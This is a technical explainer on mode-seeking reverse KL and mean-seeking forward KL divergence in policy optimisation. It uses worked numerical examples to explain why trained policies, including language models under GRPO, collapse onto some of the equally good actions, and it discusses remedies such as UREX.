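# Mode-Seeking and Mean-Seeking KL Divergence in Policy Optimisation, and Why Policies Collapse onto Some of the Good Actions

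## Policies, targets set by rewards, and the two KL divergences

Policy optimisation is the part of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly so that it earns more reward. A policy is a probability distribution over actions given a situation, with parameters that training can change. The actions might be torques at a robot's joint or whole written answers from a language model. Trained policies often put nearly all their probability on a few of the actions that earn high reward, and almost none on others that are about equally good. Researchers call this collapse, mode collapse or diversity collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a common sign of this in language models trained on problems whose answers a program can check: accuracy on a single attempt goes up, while pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, frequently goes down.

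Many explanations of collapse rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the most common set-ups, training on reward amounts to fitting the policy to a target distribution defined by the reward, with KL divergence measuring the mismatch. The divergence can be computed in two directions, which penalise different kinds of mismatch. Textbooks call one direction mode-seeking, because minimising it tends to fit the policy to one mode (a separate region of actions with high probability under the target) and leave out the rest. They call the other mean-seeking or mode-covering, because minimising it tends to spread the policy over all the modes and the poor actions between them.

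### Policies and the policy gradient

Each action earns a reward, R. When actions have later consequences, as in a game, the relevant quantity is the action value Q, which is the total reward expected from taking the action and then following the policy, usually with later rewards discounted. When a language model answers one question and stops, the whole answer is a single action, so Q is just R.

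When the actions form a finite list, the standard choice is a softmax policy. It has one adjustable number θ(a) for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Such a policy can represent any distribution that gives every action a nonzero probability. (A language model applies a softmax at every token, so every possible answer has at least a tiny probability.) For continuous actions such as a torque, the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, a bell curve with an adjustable mean and width but only one peak. The set of distributions that a policy can represent is its policy family, and much of the argument about collapse depends on whether that family contains the target.

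To improve a policy by small steps, one needs the derivative of the expected reward, Σ π(a) R(a), with respect to the parameters. Taken literally, this is a sum over every possible action, which nobody can compute when the actions are all the answers a language model could write. The way round it is to rewrite ∇π(a) as π(a) ∇log π(a), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

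∇ E_π[R] = E_π[ R(a) ∇log π(a) ]

This is the policy gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, describe the simplest algorithm that uses it, REINFORCE, which samples an answer, scores it, and moves the parameters to raise the answer's log-probability in proportion to the score. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the score, typically the average reward, to make the individual steps less noisy. The average step stays the same because probabilities sum to one, so E_π[∇log π(a)] is zero. With several situations and delayed rewards, Q replaces R.

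*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the dominant method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Its objective also includes a KL penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy. The original run used 64 answers per prompt and a β of 0.04.

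### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ].

In words, draw actions from p and average the logarithm of how much more probable they are under p than under q. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Swapping p and q changes the answer, because the swap changes which distribution does the averaging. Write π for the policy and T for the target. Then

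reverse KL = KL(π‖T) = Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / T(a) ], an average over the policy's actions;

forward KL = KL(T‖π) = Σ T(a) log [ T(a) / π(a) ], an average over the target's actions.

Take three actions, of which A and C are good and B is bad. The target splits nearly all its probability between A and C. The policy has collapsed onto A. With natural logarithms, the terms are these:

| Action | Target T | Policy π | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
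|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.679 | −0.340 |
| B (bad) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.007 | 0.014 |
| C (good) | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.039 | 1.907 |
| Sum | | | 0.63 | 1.58 |

The forward KL is larger than the reverse KL because of C, the good action that the policy has dropped. C's term is 1.95 higher in the forward KL, while A's term is only 1.02 lower. In the forward KL, C's term has a fixed weight of 0.49, and its logarithm grows without limit as π(C) shrinks. In the reverse KL, the weight is π(C) itself, so C's term goes to zero as π(C) does. The reverse KL then penalises the loss of C only indirectly, because the probability that C lost has gone to A, which now has more than the target gives it. This penalty is bounded. If the policy put all its probability on A, the reverse KL would be log(1/0.49), about 0.71, and the forward KL would be infinite.

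Now suppose the policy instead gives each action a probability of one third. It covers both good actions but also puts a third of its probability on B. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions, so B's term has a weight of one third, and B is almost seventeen times as probable under the policy as under the target. B's term is therefore 0.94, and the total is 0.68. In the forward KL, B's term has a weight of only 0.02, and the total is 0.32. The uniform policy is thus a much better fit than the collapsed one by forward KL (0.32 against 1.58), but a slightly worse fit by reverse KL (0.68 against 0.63).

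In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) offer the mnemonic that the forward direction concerns the target's full support (every action to which it gives probability), while the reverse direction can restrict the support. They also point out that if the policy family contains the target, both directions have the same best solution, the target itself. Otherwise, the two directions differ on which imperfect fit is better. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mean-seeking" tend to leave out this condition.

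Infinite values also arise in practice. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers the filtered reference, the reference policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to one. The filtered reference gives every incorrect answer zero probability, while a language model always gives incorrect answers some probability, so the reverse KL from any language model to the filtered reference is infinite, however accurate the model. The forward KL avoids this problem because it averages over correct answers only.

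### The target that a reward defines

Expected reward alone is a poor guide to what distribution a policy should have. If one answer has the highest reward, the best policy puts all its probability on that answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this does not come from weak exploration or a faulty reward, since the optimum is still a single answer even when every answer is sampled and scored perfectly. If many answers tie for the highest reward, as they do when a checker awards 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, all policies that give only those answers have the same expected reward. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that varies over thousands of correct answers both score 1.

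Practitioners therefore add a term, and either of the two common choices picks out a unique best distribution. One is an entropy bonus. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Over all possible distributions, the one that maximises E_π[Q] + βH(π) is

T(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(Q(b)/β) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann distribution. The regularisation strength β sets how sharply it favours high values: a large β flattens the distribution and a small one piles the probability onto the best actions. The target in the table above is an example. Give A and C a value of 1 and B a value of 0, and set β to about 0.31, so that exp(1/β) is 24.5. The three actions then get weights of 24.5, 1 and 24.5, and dividing by their sum, 50, gives 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49.

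The other choice, standard for language models, is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

J(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(π‖ref),

and the distribution that maximises it is

T(a) = ref(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

with Z again the sum that normalises it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read this as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies, and the target is the posterior. The prior leaves its mark. Keep the rewards and the β of the example, and let the reference give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target is then roughly 0.84, 0.02 and 0.14. A and C earn the same reward, yet A is six times as probable as C, exactly as it was in the reference.

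An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two terms: −KL(π‖ref) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log ref(a). If the reference is uniform, the second term is constant, so only the entropy term depends on the policy.

### Maximising the penalised objective fits the policy to the target

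The link between this objective and reverse KL takes a few lines of algebra. Taking logarithms in the formula for the target and solving for the reward gives

R(a) = β log T(a) − β log ref(a) + β log Z.

Substitute this into the objective, writing out the penalty as an average over the policy's actions:

J(π) = E_π[ R(a) − β log π(a) + β log ref(a) ]

= E_π[ β log T(a) + β log Z − β log π(a) ]

= β log Z − β KL(π‖T).

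The reference cancels in the second line and remains only inside T and Z. Since Z does not depend on the policy, raising J is the same as lowering the reverse KL to the target T. Korbak and colleagues give this proof in their distribution-matching paper. The result also holds within any restricted family of policies, where the policy with the highest penalised reward is the one with the smallest reverse KL to T. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that each exact gradient step on J is a gradient step on the reverse KL, up to a constant factor.

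We can check the entropy-bonus version by hand with the three-action example. The collapsed policy earns an expected reward of 0.99 and an entropy bonus of 0.035, for a total of 1.025. On the other side of the identity, β log Z is 1.223 and the reverse KL is 0.63, which β scales to 0.198. Subtracting this from 1.223 also gives 1.025. The uniform policy scores slightly less, 1.010, so training would settle on the collapsed policy if these two were the only ones available. The target itself would score 1.223, the full value of β log Z.

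The reverse direction follows from averaging both the reward and the penalty over the policy's own actions, so nobody has to choose it. This averaging also makes the reverse KL convenient, because its gradient needs only samples from the policy, whereas the forward KL needs samples from the target, which Chan and colleagues note can take a lot of computation to obtain.

The identity requires β to be positive. Some recent training of reasoning models drops the penalty, which leaves T undefined because its formula divides by β. Chan and colleagues treat this case as a limit. As β goes to zero, β times the reverse KL approaches minus the expected action value, plus a constant, and the gradient of this limit gives the ordinary policy-gradient update. One can still call such training reverse-KL fitting, but in a weaker sense, because the limit no longer determines which distribution to fit over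 tied answers.

### The penalty and the distance to the target

The same training run involves two KL divergences, which the literature often conflates. KL(π‖ref) is a penalty that measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and it helps to define the target. KL(π‖T) measures how far the policy is from that target, and training reduces it. The two move in opposite directions. In the example with the 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 reference, the policy begins as a copy of the reference, so the penalty is zero and the reverse KL to the target is 0.62. If training succeeds completely, the reverse KL falls to zero and the penalty rises to 0.28. Korbak and colleagues warn in their Bayesian paper that these are different quantities. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that a KL term that holds a policy near an earlier one changes the target but leaves open how to fit the policy to that target.

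Confusing the two divergences matters because "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" are used to describe both the policy's divergence from the reference and its divergence from the target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls a penalty of KL(ref‖π) mode-covering and a penalty of KL(π‖ref) more mode-seeking. It finds that KL(π‖ref) works better for a small language model on mathematics, probably because KL(ref‖π) keeps the policy more random than is useful. These labels fairly describe how the policy relates to the reference, but the reference's modes include many wrong answers, and collapse means losing modes of the target. Reversing the penalty changes the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues show, but does not turn training into a forward-KL fit.

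Names and code both add to the confusion. *DeepSeekMath* estimates its penalty at each sampled token as ref/π − log(ref/π) − 1. With samples from the current policy, this expression averages to KL(π‖ref), as intended, but its derivative averages to the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(ref‖π). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several implementations that fail to produce the intended gradient. It calls the result in this case reverse KL regularisation, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues call it forward. Dymetman's statement that GRPO optimises precisely the penalised objective is therefore true of the objective on paper but only roughly true of the usual implementation.

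Developers add the penalty partly to prevent collapse, but *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that holding a model close to its original version can also limit how much its reward improves. Policies trained with the penalty still collapse onto some of the good actions, and the identity allows more than one explanation. The usual one, which *The Choice of Divergence* adopts, is that reverse KL may lead a policy that cannot match its target to fit part of it and drop the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the target often has only one substantial mode, so even a perfect fit would look collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to the expected-return objective and the way learning shifts probability between outcomes under it. Others doubt that concentration is a fault at all, since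 a policy needs only one good action to earn its reward.

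## Fitting a one-peaked policy to a target with two peaks

The usual explanation of collapse starts with a policy that cannot represent its target. The textbook case is a Gaussian policy and a target with two peaks, and most of its numbers can be worked out by hand. Take a single continuous action a, such as a torque, and the target

T(a) = 0.4·N(−2, 0.5²) + 0.6·N(2, 0.5²),

where N(m, s²) is the Gaussian density with mean m and standard deviation s. The peak at −2 holds 40% of the probability and the peak at 2 holds 60%. With an entropy bonus of strength β, a reward of β log T(a) defines exactly this target. An action of 2 then earns 0.41β more than an action of −2, and 7.5β more than an action of 0. So there are two good regions, one slightly better than the other, with poor actions in between.

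The policy is a single Gaussian with a trainable mean m and standard deviation s. The same problem arises in real algorithms. *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes how Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for continuous control, fits a Gaussian policy to the Boltzmann distribution over action values by reducing the reverse KL. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most algorithms of this type use the reverse direction and a handful use the forward one.

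### Forward KL matches the mean and the variance

Forward KL averages over the target's actions, so the target's own log-density contributes only a constant. Writing out the logarithm of the Gaussian leaves

KL(T‖π) = constant + log s + E_T[(a − m)²] / (2s²).

Only the last term depends on m, and it is smallest when m is the target's mean. With m fixed there, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero makes s² equal to the target's variance:

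m = 0.4·(−2) + 0.6·2 = 0.4

s² = 0.5² + 0.4·0.6·4² = 4.09, so s is about 2.02.

Of the variance, 0.25 comes from the width of each peak and 3.84 from the distance of 4 between them. Fitting a policy by matching the target's mean and variance is called moment matching. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule for two peaks of equal weight. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) shows that it holds for every exponential family, a class that includes Gaussian and softmax policies, with the family's own features in place of the mean and variance. Only one Gaussian has the required mean and variance, so forward KL has a single minimum here, and descent reaches it from any starting point.

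The result would make a bad policy, because its most probable action is 0.4, where the target's density is only about 0.003, compared with 0.48 at the right-hand peak. Only 48% of the policy's actions land within 1 unit of either peak, compared with 95% of the target's. Shah and colleagues describe this as the practical drawback of the forward direction, because the policy more often takes actions that don't belong to any peak and performs poorly.

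Forward KL is nevertheless far lower for this wide policy than for one centred on the better peak, such as N(2, 0.5²). The left-hand peak is 4 units, or eight standard deviations, from the centre of that narrower policy. For actions around the left-hand peak, the narrower policy's log-density is on average 32 lower than that of an equally narrow Gaussian centred there. These actions have 40% of the target's probability, so they add 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 to the forward KL. Small corrections for the weights of the two peaks bring the total to 12.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), compared with 0.72 for the wide policy.

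### Reverse KL has a minimum near each peak

Reverse KL averages the log ratio of policy to target over the policy's own actions. A policy of N(2, 0.5²) takes almost all its actions near the right-hand peak, where the target is very nearly 0.6·N(2, 0.5²). The ratio is therefore about 1/0.6 at almost every action the policy takes, and the reverse KL is about −log 0.6, or 0.51. The same argument for a policy on the left-hand peak gives −log 0.4, or 0.92.

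The reverse KL of the right-hand fit depends on how much probability the left-hand peak holds, but not on where that peak is. Moving the peak from −2 to −20 leaves the reverse KL at 0.51 but raises the forward KL from 12 to almost 390.

The following table compares the fits. Its last column gives the average reward, measured from that of the right-hand fit.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average reward |
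|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand peak | 2 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Left-hand peak | −2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 0.92 | −0.41β |
| Moment-matched | 0.40 | 2.02 | 0.72 | 2.10 | −3.0β |
| Wide minimum of reverse KL | 0.32 | 1.71 | 0.76 | 1.88 | −2.6β |

The last row shows a complication that most accounts leave out. Wang and colleagues write that the moment-matched fit is typically a saddle point or a local maximum of reverse KL. For this target it is neither, because reverse KL still falls as the policy narrows from there. Solving the two gradient conditions numerically gives a third, shallow minimum at a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 1.71. So a reverse-KL fit can also average over the peaks, but at a much higher loss than a fit to either one.

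The best reverse-KL fit goes to the peak that holds the most probability, even if another peak is higher. Minka illustrates this with a tall, narrow peak beside a short, wide one. If the left-hand peak in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be more than three times as high as the right-hand one, and the best single action would be −2. The best reverse-KL fit would still be on the right, with a divergence of 0.51 against 0.92 on the left, because the entropy bonus for a wider policy outweighs the reward it gives up. "Mode-seeking" is therefore not quite the same as seeking the highest reward, except in the limit of small β.

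The same pattern appears with discrete actions when the policy family is restricted. In another of Minka's examples, two binary variables are always equal: both are 0 with probability 1/4, and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent, much as a policy would if it chose two parts of an action separately. The forward-KL fit matches each variable's own probabilities, but it gives 3/8 of its probability to mismatched pairs, which never occur under the target. The reverse-KL fit puts all its probability on the pair of 1s, and putting it all on the pair of 0s is a worse local minimum. The reverse KL at each minimum is again minus the logarithm of that pair's weight, which is 0.29 for the pair of 1s and 1.39 for the pair of 0s.

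### Why descent can stop at the worse peak

The right-hand fit is better than the left-hand one by reverse KL, average reward and the penalised objective. But a policy on the left-hand peak can stay there indefinitely, because gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss.

For the mean, that slope has a simple form. Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, write a bell-shaped approximation as a fixed shape shifted by m. Shifting the shape does not change its entropy, so the gradient of reverse KL comes entirely from the target:

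∂KL(π‖T)/∂m = −E_π[ slope of log T at a ].

Each step therefore moves the mean in the direction in which log T rises, averaged over the policy's actions. Near −2, log T falls on both sides, so the slopes cancel for a policy centred there. Log T begins to rise towards the better peak beyond the midpoint, which is four standard deviations from the mean of a N(−2, 0.5²) policy. This policy samples an action beyond the midpoint about once in 32,000 draws, and an action greater than 1 about once in a billion.

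If the policy's mean moves from −2 to 2 while its standard deviation stays at 0.5, the reverse KL rises from 0.92 to about 5.4 near the middle, then falls to 0.51. Widening the policy first reduces this increase, but any path out of the left-hand minimum must still reach a reverse KL of at least about 2.06, so a method that takes only small downhill steps will not get across.

The policy's starting mean therefore determines which peak it reaches. With the standard deviation held at 0.5, a policy whose mean starts below about −0.04 moves to the left-hand peak, and one that starts above that value moves to the right-hand peak. The right-hand peak's greater weight shifts the dividing line only slightly left of centre. A policy that starts at −0.5 moves to the left-hand peak, even though the right-hand peak is better and not much further away.

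When the width is adjustable, there is also the wide minimum. Exact descent from the moment-matched fit narrows the policy until it settles there. The barrier between this minimum and the right-hand valley is less than 0.01 nats high, so noise in sampled gradients would probably carry the policy over it to the better peak. The barrier on the left is about 0.18 nats high. A wide start is therefore safer than a narrow one in this example, though this depends on the target.

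A theorem by Margossian and Saul helps explain why reverse KL sometimes gives a compromise between the peaks. If the target is symmetric about a point and the policy is symmetric about its own mean, then the slope of reverse KL with respect to the mean is zero when the mean is at the target's point of symmetry. If log T is also concave, which rules out two separate peaks, that point is the only minimum. With two equal peaks, only the zero-slope result applies, so the midpoint could be a local maximum or a local minimum of the loss as the mean varies. If the worked example had equal weights, the midpoint would be a local maximum for policies with a standard deviation below about 1.6 and a local minimum for wider ones. Moving a narrow policy from the midpoint to either side can reduce the loss. A wide policy already takes many actions near both peaks, and moving it towards one means moving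 it away from the other.

### The loss surfaces of the Bimodal Bandit

Chan and colleagues mapped both divergences for a similar problem, which they call the Bimodal Bandit. (A bandit is a problem in which each action earns an immediate reward and has no later consequences.) Actions run from −1 to 1, and the reward is

Q(a) = exp(−½((2a + 1)/0.2)²) + 1.5·exp(−½((2a − 1)/0.2)²).

The reward has a bump of height 1 at −0.5 and one of height 1.5 at 0.5, each with a width of 0.1, and is close to zero elsewhere. The policy samples from a Gaussian and passes the sample through tanh, which keeps the action in range. The best mean for the underlying Gaussian is therefore 0.55, since tanh(0.55) is about 0.5. Chan and colleagues computed the loss by numerical integration over a grid of means and standard deviations at five values of β, so the loss surfaces contain no sampling noise.

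Forward KL has one minimum, while reverse KL has two, one for each peak of the target, with higher values between them. Chan and colleagues expect descent on forward KL to find the global minimum more often than descent on reverse KL, which is likely to end at either of its two minima.

The two valleys remain even when β is zero, although the Boltzmann target then has only one peak, because all its probability moves to the action 0.5 as β shrinks to zero. At β = 0 the loss is minus the expected reward, and a narrow policy on the lower bump stays there because moving in either direction would lower its reward. A policy can therefore get stuck on a worse action even when the target has no second mode to fit, so a policy concentrated on an inferior action is not by itself evidence of a failure to cover the target.

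As β rises, the ridge between the two reverse-KL valleys becomes less steep. The best mean under forward KL moves towards 0, the midpoint between the peaks. The best mean under reverse KL moves there more slowly, but at a high enough β it also reaches 0, so reverse KL then averages over the peaks too. Chan and colleagues say this happens because a policy on one peak would have too little entropy.

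The target flattens quickly as β increases. At β = 1, its density at the best action is about 4.5 times its density where the reward is zero. At β = 10 the ratio is only 1.16, so the target is nearly uniform over the whole range, and a narrow policy fits it badly under either direction of the KL divergence.

The worked example behaves in the same way when β is raised and the reward is kept fixed. The target's two peaks stay in the same places, because changing β only rescales the logarithm of the density, but the dip between them gets shallower. Once β is a little over three times its original value, the two reverse-KL minima near the peaks have disappeared. At four times the original value, the only minimum is at a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, close to the kind of fit that forward KL gives. Whether the policy fits one peak or averages over both therefore depends on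 β as well as on the direction of the divergence.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether the valleys matter when actions have later consequences. In their Switch-Stay problem, staying in one state gives a reward of 1 per step. Switching to the other state gives a one-time reward of −1, but staying there gives 2 per step, so switching is better over time. They trained Gaussian policies from 1,000 starting points with 500 gradient steps each. With β at zero, some reverse-KL runs ended at suboptimal policies. Forward-KL runs generally ended further from the best plain reward than reverse-KL runs, because the policies stayed more random. When the researchers replaced exact integration with sampled actions, reverse-KL runs also ended at new poor solutions, even with 500 samples per update. Forward-KL runs changed little.

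So forward KL led to a solution more reliably, but the reverse-KL solution was better when descent found it. The extra randomness of a forward-KL policy also helped with exploration in a maze. However, Chan and colleagues found only minimal differences between the two directions on standard continuous-control benchmarks. They suspect that the action values in those tasks mostly have one peak, so a Gaussian can fit the target reasonably well with either direction.

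### When the labels apply

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mean-seeking" describe imperfect fits, and GX-Chen and colleagues apply them only to policy families too restricted for the divergence to reach zero. In the worked example, a policy made of two Gaussians with adjustable weights could match T exactly. That match would be the optimum for both directions of the KL divergence, so neither would favour dropping a peak or filling the gap.

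Even when the fit is imperfect, whether forward KL is mean-seeking depends on the shape of the policy. In *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, Stephenson and Broderick compare two positions for a symmetric approximation to a target with two identical peaks: at the midpoint and on one peak. Forward KL is at least as low at the midpoint if the logarithm of the approximation's density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian, and at least as low on one peak if it is convex. This is because the shape determines how quickly the penalty for a distant peak grows. Under a Gaussian, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, which produced the 12.8 nats in the worked example. A heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t gives distant actions much more probability, so the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The theorem does not strictly cover Student's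 t, whose density is log-concave near the centre and log-convex in the tails, but Stephenson and Broderick argue that it should tend towards one peak when the peaks are far apart.

Training may also fail to reach a shared optimum. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) studies a target made of two Gaussians and an approximation of the same form, with the correct weights already set. (Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution with a simpler one, normally by minimising reverse KL.) When the peaks are close, descent always ends with one component on each. Beyond a critical separation, descent can also settle with both components on the same side. When the peaks are far apart, this happens if both components start on the same side of the midpoint. The paper reports the same failure in a normalising flow, a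 neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. The flow covered both peaks when they were 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, but only one when they were 3.1 away.

Starting with a wide approximation did not solve this problem. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, used two Gaussians with fixed, equal weights to approximate a 512-dimensional target whose peaks had weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Both components started wide enough to overlap both peaks, but they quickly shrank to the width of a single peak and ended up on the same one. The components ended up on separate peaks when the researchers changed the target instead. They started with the equivalent of a β 90 times its final value, which merged the two peaks, and lowered it gradually. β had to stay above about nine times its final value long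 enough for the components to move apart before the peaks separated. Starting from a higher β allowed more exploration but required a longer run.

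## The view that reverse KL causes collapse

A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so when the target has two, it must drop one or average over them. The best-known explanation of collapse extends this point to neural networks, whose policy families are much larger. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, wrote that descent on reverse KL tends to end in a local optimum that omits some of the target's modes, even with an entropy bonus. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, make the same diagnosis for language models trained against a checker. As β falls towards zero, the target of the penalised objective approaches the filtered reference, which keeps every correct answer in the same proportions as the reference policy. The trained model is less diverse than this target, and Kruszewski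 and colleagues attribute the difference to the divergence used to fit a restricted family of policies to it.

### From reverse KL to the ordinary policy gradient

This view covers most of reinforcement learning only if ordinary algorithms reduce reverse KL, including those without an entropy bonus. Chan and colleagues show the connection by differentiating the divergence to the Boltzmann target, which an entropy bonus defines. Multiplied by β, the divergence is

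β KL(π‖T) = β log Z − E_π[Q] − β H(π).

With the action values held fixed, its gradient is

∇ β KL(π‖T) = −Σ Q(a) ∇π(a) − β ∇H(π)

= −E_π[ (Q(a) − β log π(a)) ∇log π(a) ].

As β goes to zero, the gradient of the loss reduces to −E_π[Q(a) ∇log π(a)], the negative of the policy gradient. Gradient descent then gives the update of an actor-critic algorithm, in which one model (the critic) estimates Q and the policy (the actor) follows the policy gradient. With finitely many actions, β log Z approaches the highest action value, so the loss approaches max Q − E_π[Q], the gap between the best action's value and the policy's average.

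Chan and colleagues derive this for a single state. The result equals the full policy gradient only if Q is the policy's own action value and the algorithm weights states by how often the policy visits them. Practical algorithms often meet neither condition. Kobayashi (2021) derives the same gradient differently in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*. He defines one policy that favours good actions and another that favours bad ones, uses reverse KL to pull the trained policy towards the first and away from the second, and lets β go to zero.

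### Which algorithms reduce which divergence

Chan and colleagues sort algorithms by the direction of the divergence and by whether the target includes entropy. The main entries are these:

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Without entropy (β → 0) | Actor-critic, TRPO, PPO | Classifiers trained to predict the best action |
| With entropy (β > 0) | Soft Actor-Critic, soft Q-learning | UREX |

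Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are actor-critic methods that limit how far each update can move the policy. TRPO constrains the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and PPO usually clips the ratio of their probabilities. These restrictions control the step size, but the reward term still has the form of the reverse-KL limit.

Nachum and colleagues' UREX only partly belongs in its cell, because it adds a forward-KL term to the ordinary expected reward. The cell above it holds related methods rather than exact examples, since Chan and colleagues knew of no earlier analysis of that case. GRPO came later, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) places it with the reverse-KL methods without entropy, because it keeps PPO's clipped objective and replaces the critic with the group's mean reward.

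The top row is a good argument for the view. When several actions tie for the highest value, the reverse-KL limit is zero for any policy that takes only those actions, however unevenly. The forward-KL limit is, up to a constant, the average of −log π(a) over the tied actions, which a flexible policy minimises only by giving them all equal probability. So forward KL penalises dropping any of the best actions, even without an entropy bonus.

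### How a good answer fades

The causal story depends on how strongly each divergence pulls a neglected action back. Return to the three-action example, in which A and C are good, B is bad, the target is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and the collapsed policy is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). For a softmax policy, the slope of each divergence with respect to C's adjustable number θ(C) is

reverse KL: π(C) · [ log(π(C)/T(C)) − KL(π‖T) ];

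forward KL: π(C) − T(C).

These come to −0.045 and −0.48, so both directions push C up, but forward KL pushes about ten times as hard. If C's probability falls to 0.0001, with the difference going to A, the forward slope is −0.49 and the reverse slope shrinks to −0.0009. The reverse-KL push includes C's own probability as a factor, so it becomes very weak when that probability is far too low.

The problem is worse without an entropy term. The policy gradient moves each θ(a) in proportion to π(a) times the amount by which the action's value exceeds the average. The values of A and C both exceed the average by 0.01, but θ(A) rises 98 times as fast as θ(C) because the policy takes A 98 times as often. A's lead therefore grows even though C is just as good. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for language models, saying that once the policy finds an answer that scores well, training reinforces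 it and the policy stops exploring others.

In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the score. GRPO's score doesn't depend on how probable an answer already is, so two correct answers in a group get the same score even if the policy writes one constantly and the other almost never. An entropy bonus corrects for this by adding −β log π(a) to the score, which gives C 4.6β more than A in the example. But the bonus also favours bad actions that are improbable. Nachum and colleagues describe this kind of exploration as undirected and note that it works only with a small β, since a large one makes the policy too random.

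This explanation is weaker when β is clearly positive. In the example, descent on the exact reverse KL lowers A and raises C, so a softmax policy would recover, though slowly. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating GRPO as the case β = 0, but they describe the target as a single highest-reward answer. A policy that matched that target perfectly would be just as concentrated under forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues' version is stronger because their target keeps all the correct answers.

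### The missing samples from the target

If reverse KL causes the collapse, the obvious remedy is to minimise forward KL instead. A gradient step that reduces forward KL follows E_T[∇log π(a)], which raises the log-probability of actions sampled from the target T. In practice, we can't draw those samples. We can compute exp(Q/β) for a given answer from its reward, but sampling from T also requires knowing how that number compares with the total over all other answers. Li and colleagues give the example of finding a short tour of 20 cities, for which there are about 10¹⁸ possible tours.

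With a checker, we can sample exactly from the filtered reference by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding the wrong ones. Training on the remaining answers is called rejection sampling fine-tuning, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that it is a forward-KL fit. The method is slow when the reference policy rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each usable answer takes about 1,000 attempts. The remedies below try to get the benefit of forward KL with less compute.

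### Reweighting the policy's own samples

UREX samples from the policy and corrects for having used the wrong distribution, a technique called importance sampling. An average over the target equals an average over the policy if each action gets a weight of T(a)/π(a). The update has these steps:

1. Sample K actions (in UREX, whole action sequences) from the current policy and observe their rewards.
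2. Give each one the weight exp(R/β)/π(a).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all K weights. The unknown Z cancels.
4. Raise the log-probability of each sample in proportion to its weight.

A sample gets a large weight when its reward is high compared with its probability, which is what Nachum and colleagues mean by "under-appreciated". Suppose the collapsed policy in the example produces A three times and C once. Each A has a weight of 24.5/0.98 = 25 and the C has 24.5/0.01 = 2,450, so the C gets 97% of the total weight.

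The weighted objective requires no extra sampling or scoring, but its updates are noisy. The collapsed policy includes C in only about 4% of its groups of four, so C gets no push in most updates and a very large one in a few. Nachum and colleagues found that the weighted objective did not always work by itself, because the weights vary too much early in training, when the policy is far from the target. They therefore added the expected reward, and left out the entropy bonus because results improved without it. The optimum of the combined objective concentrates more sharply on high rewards than the Boltzmann distribution does, so UREX loses some coverage in exchange for stability.

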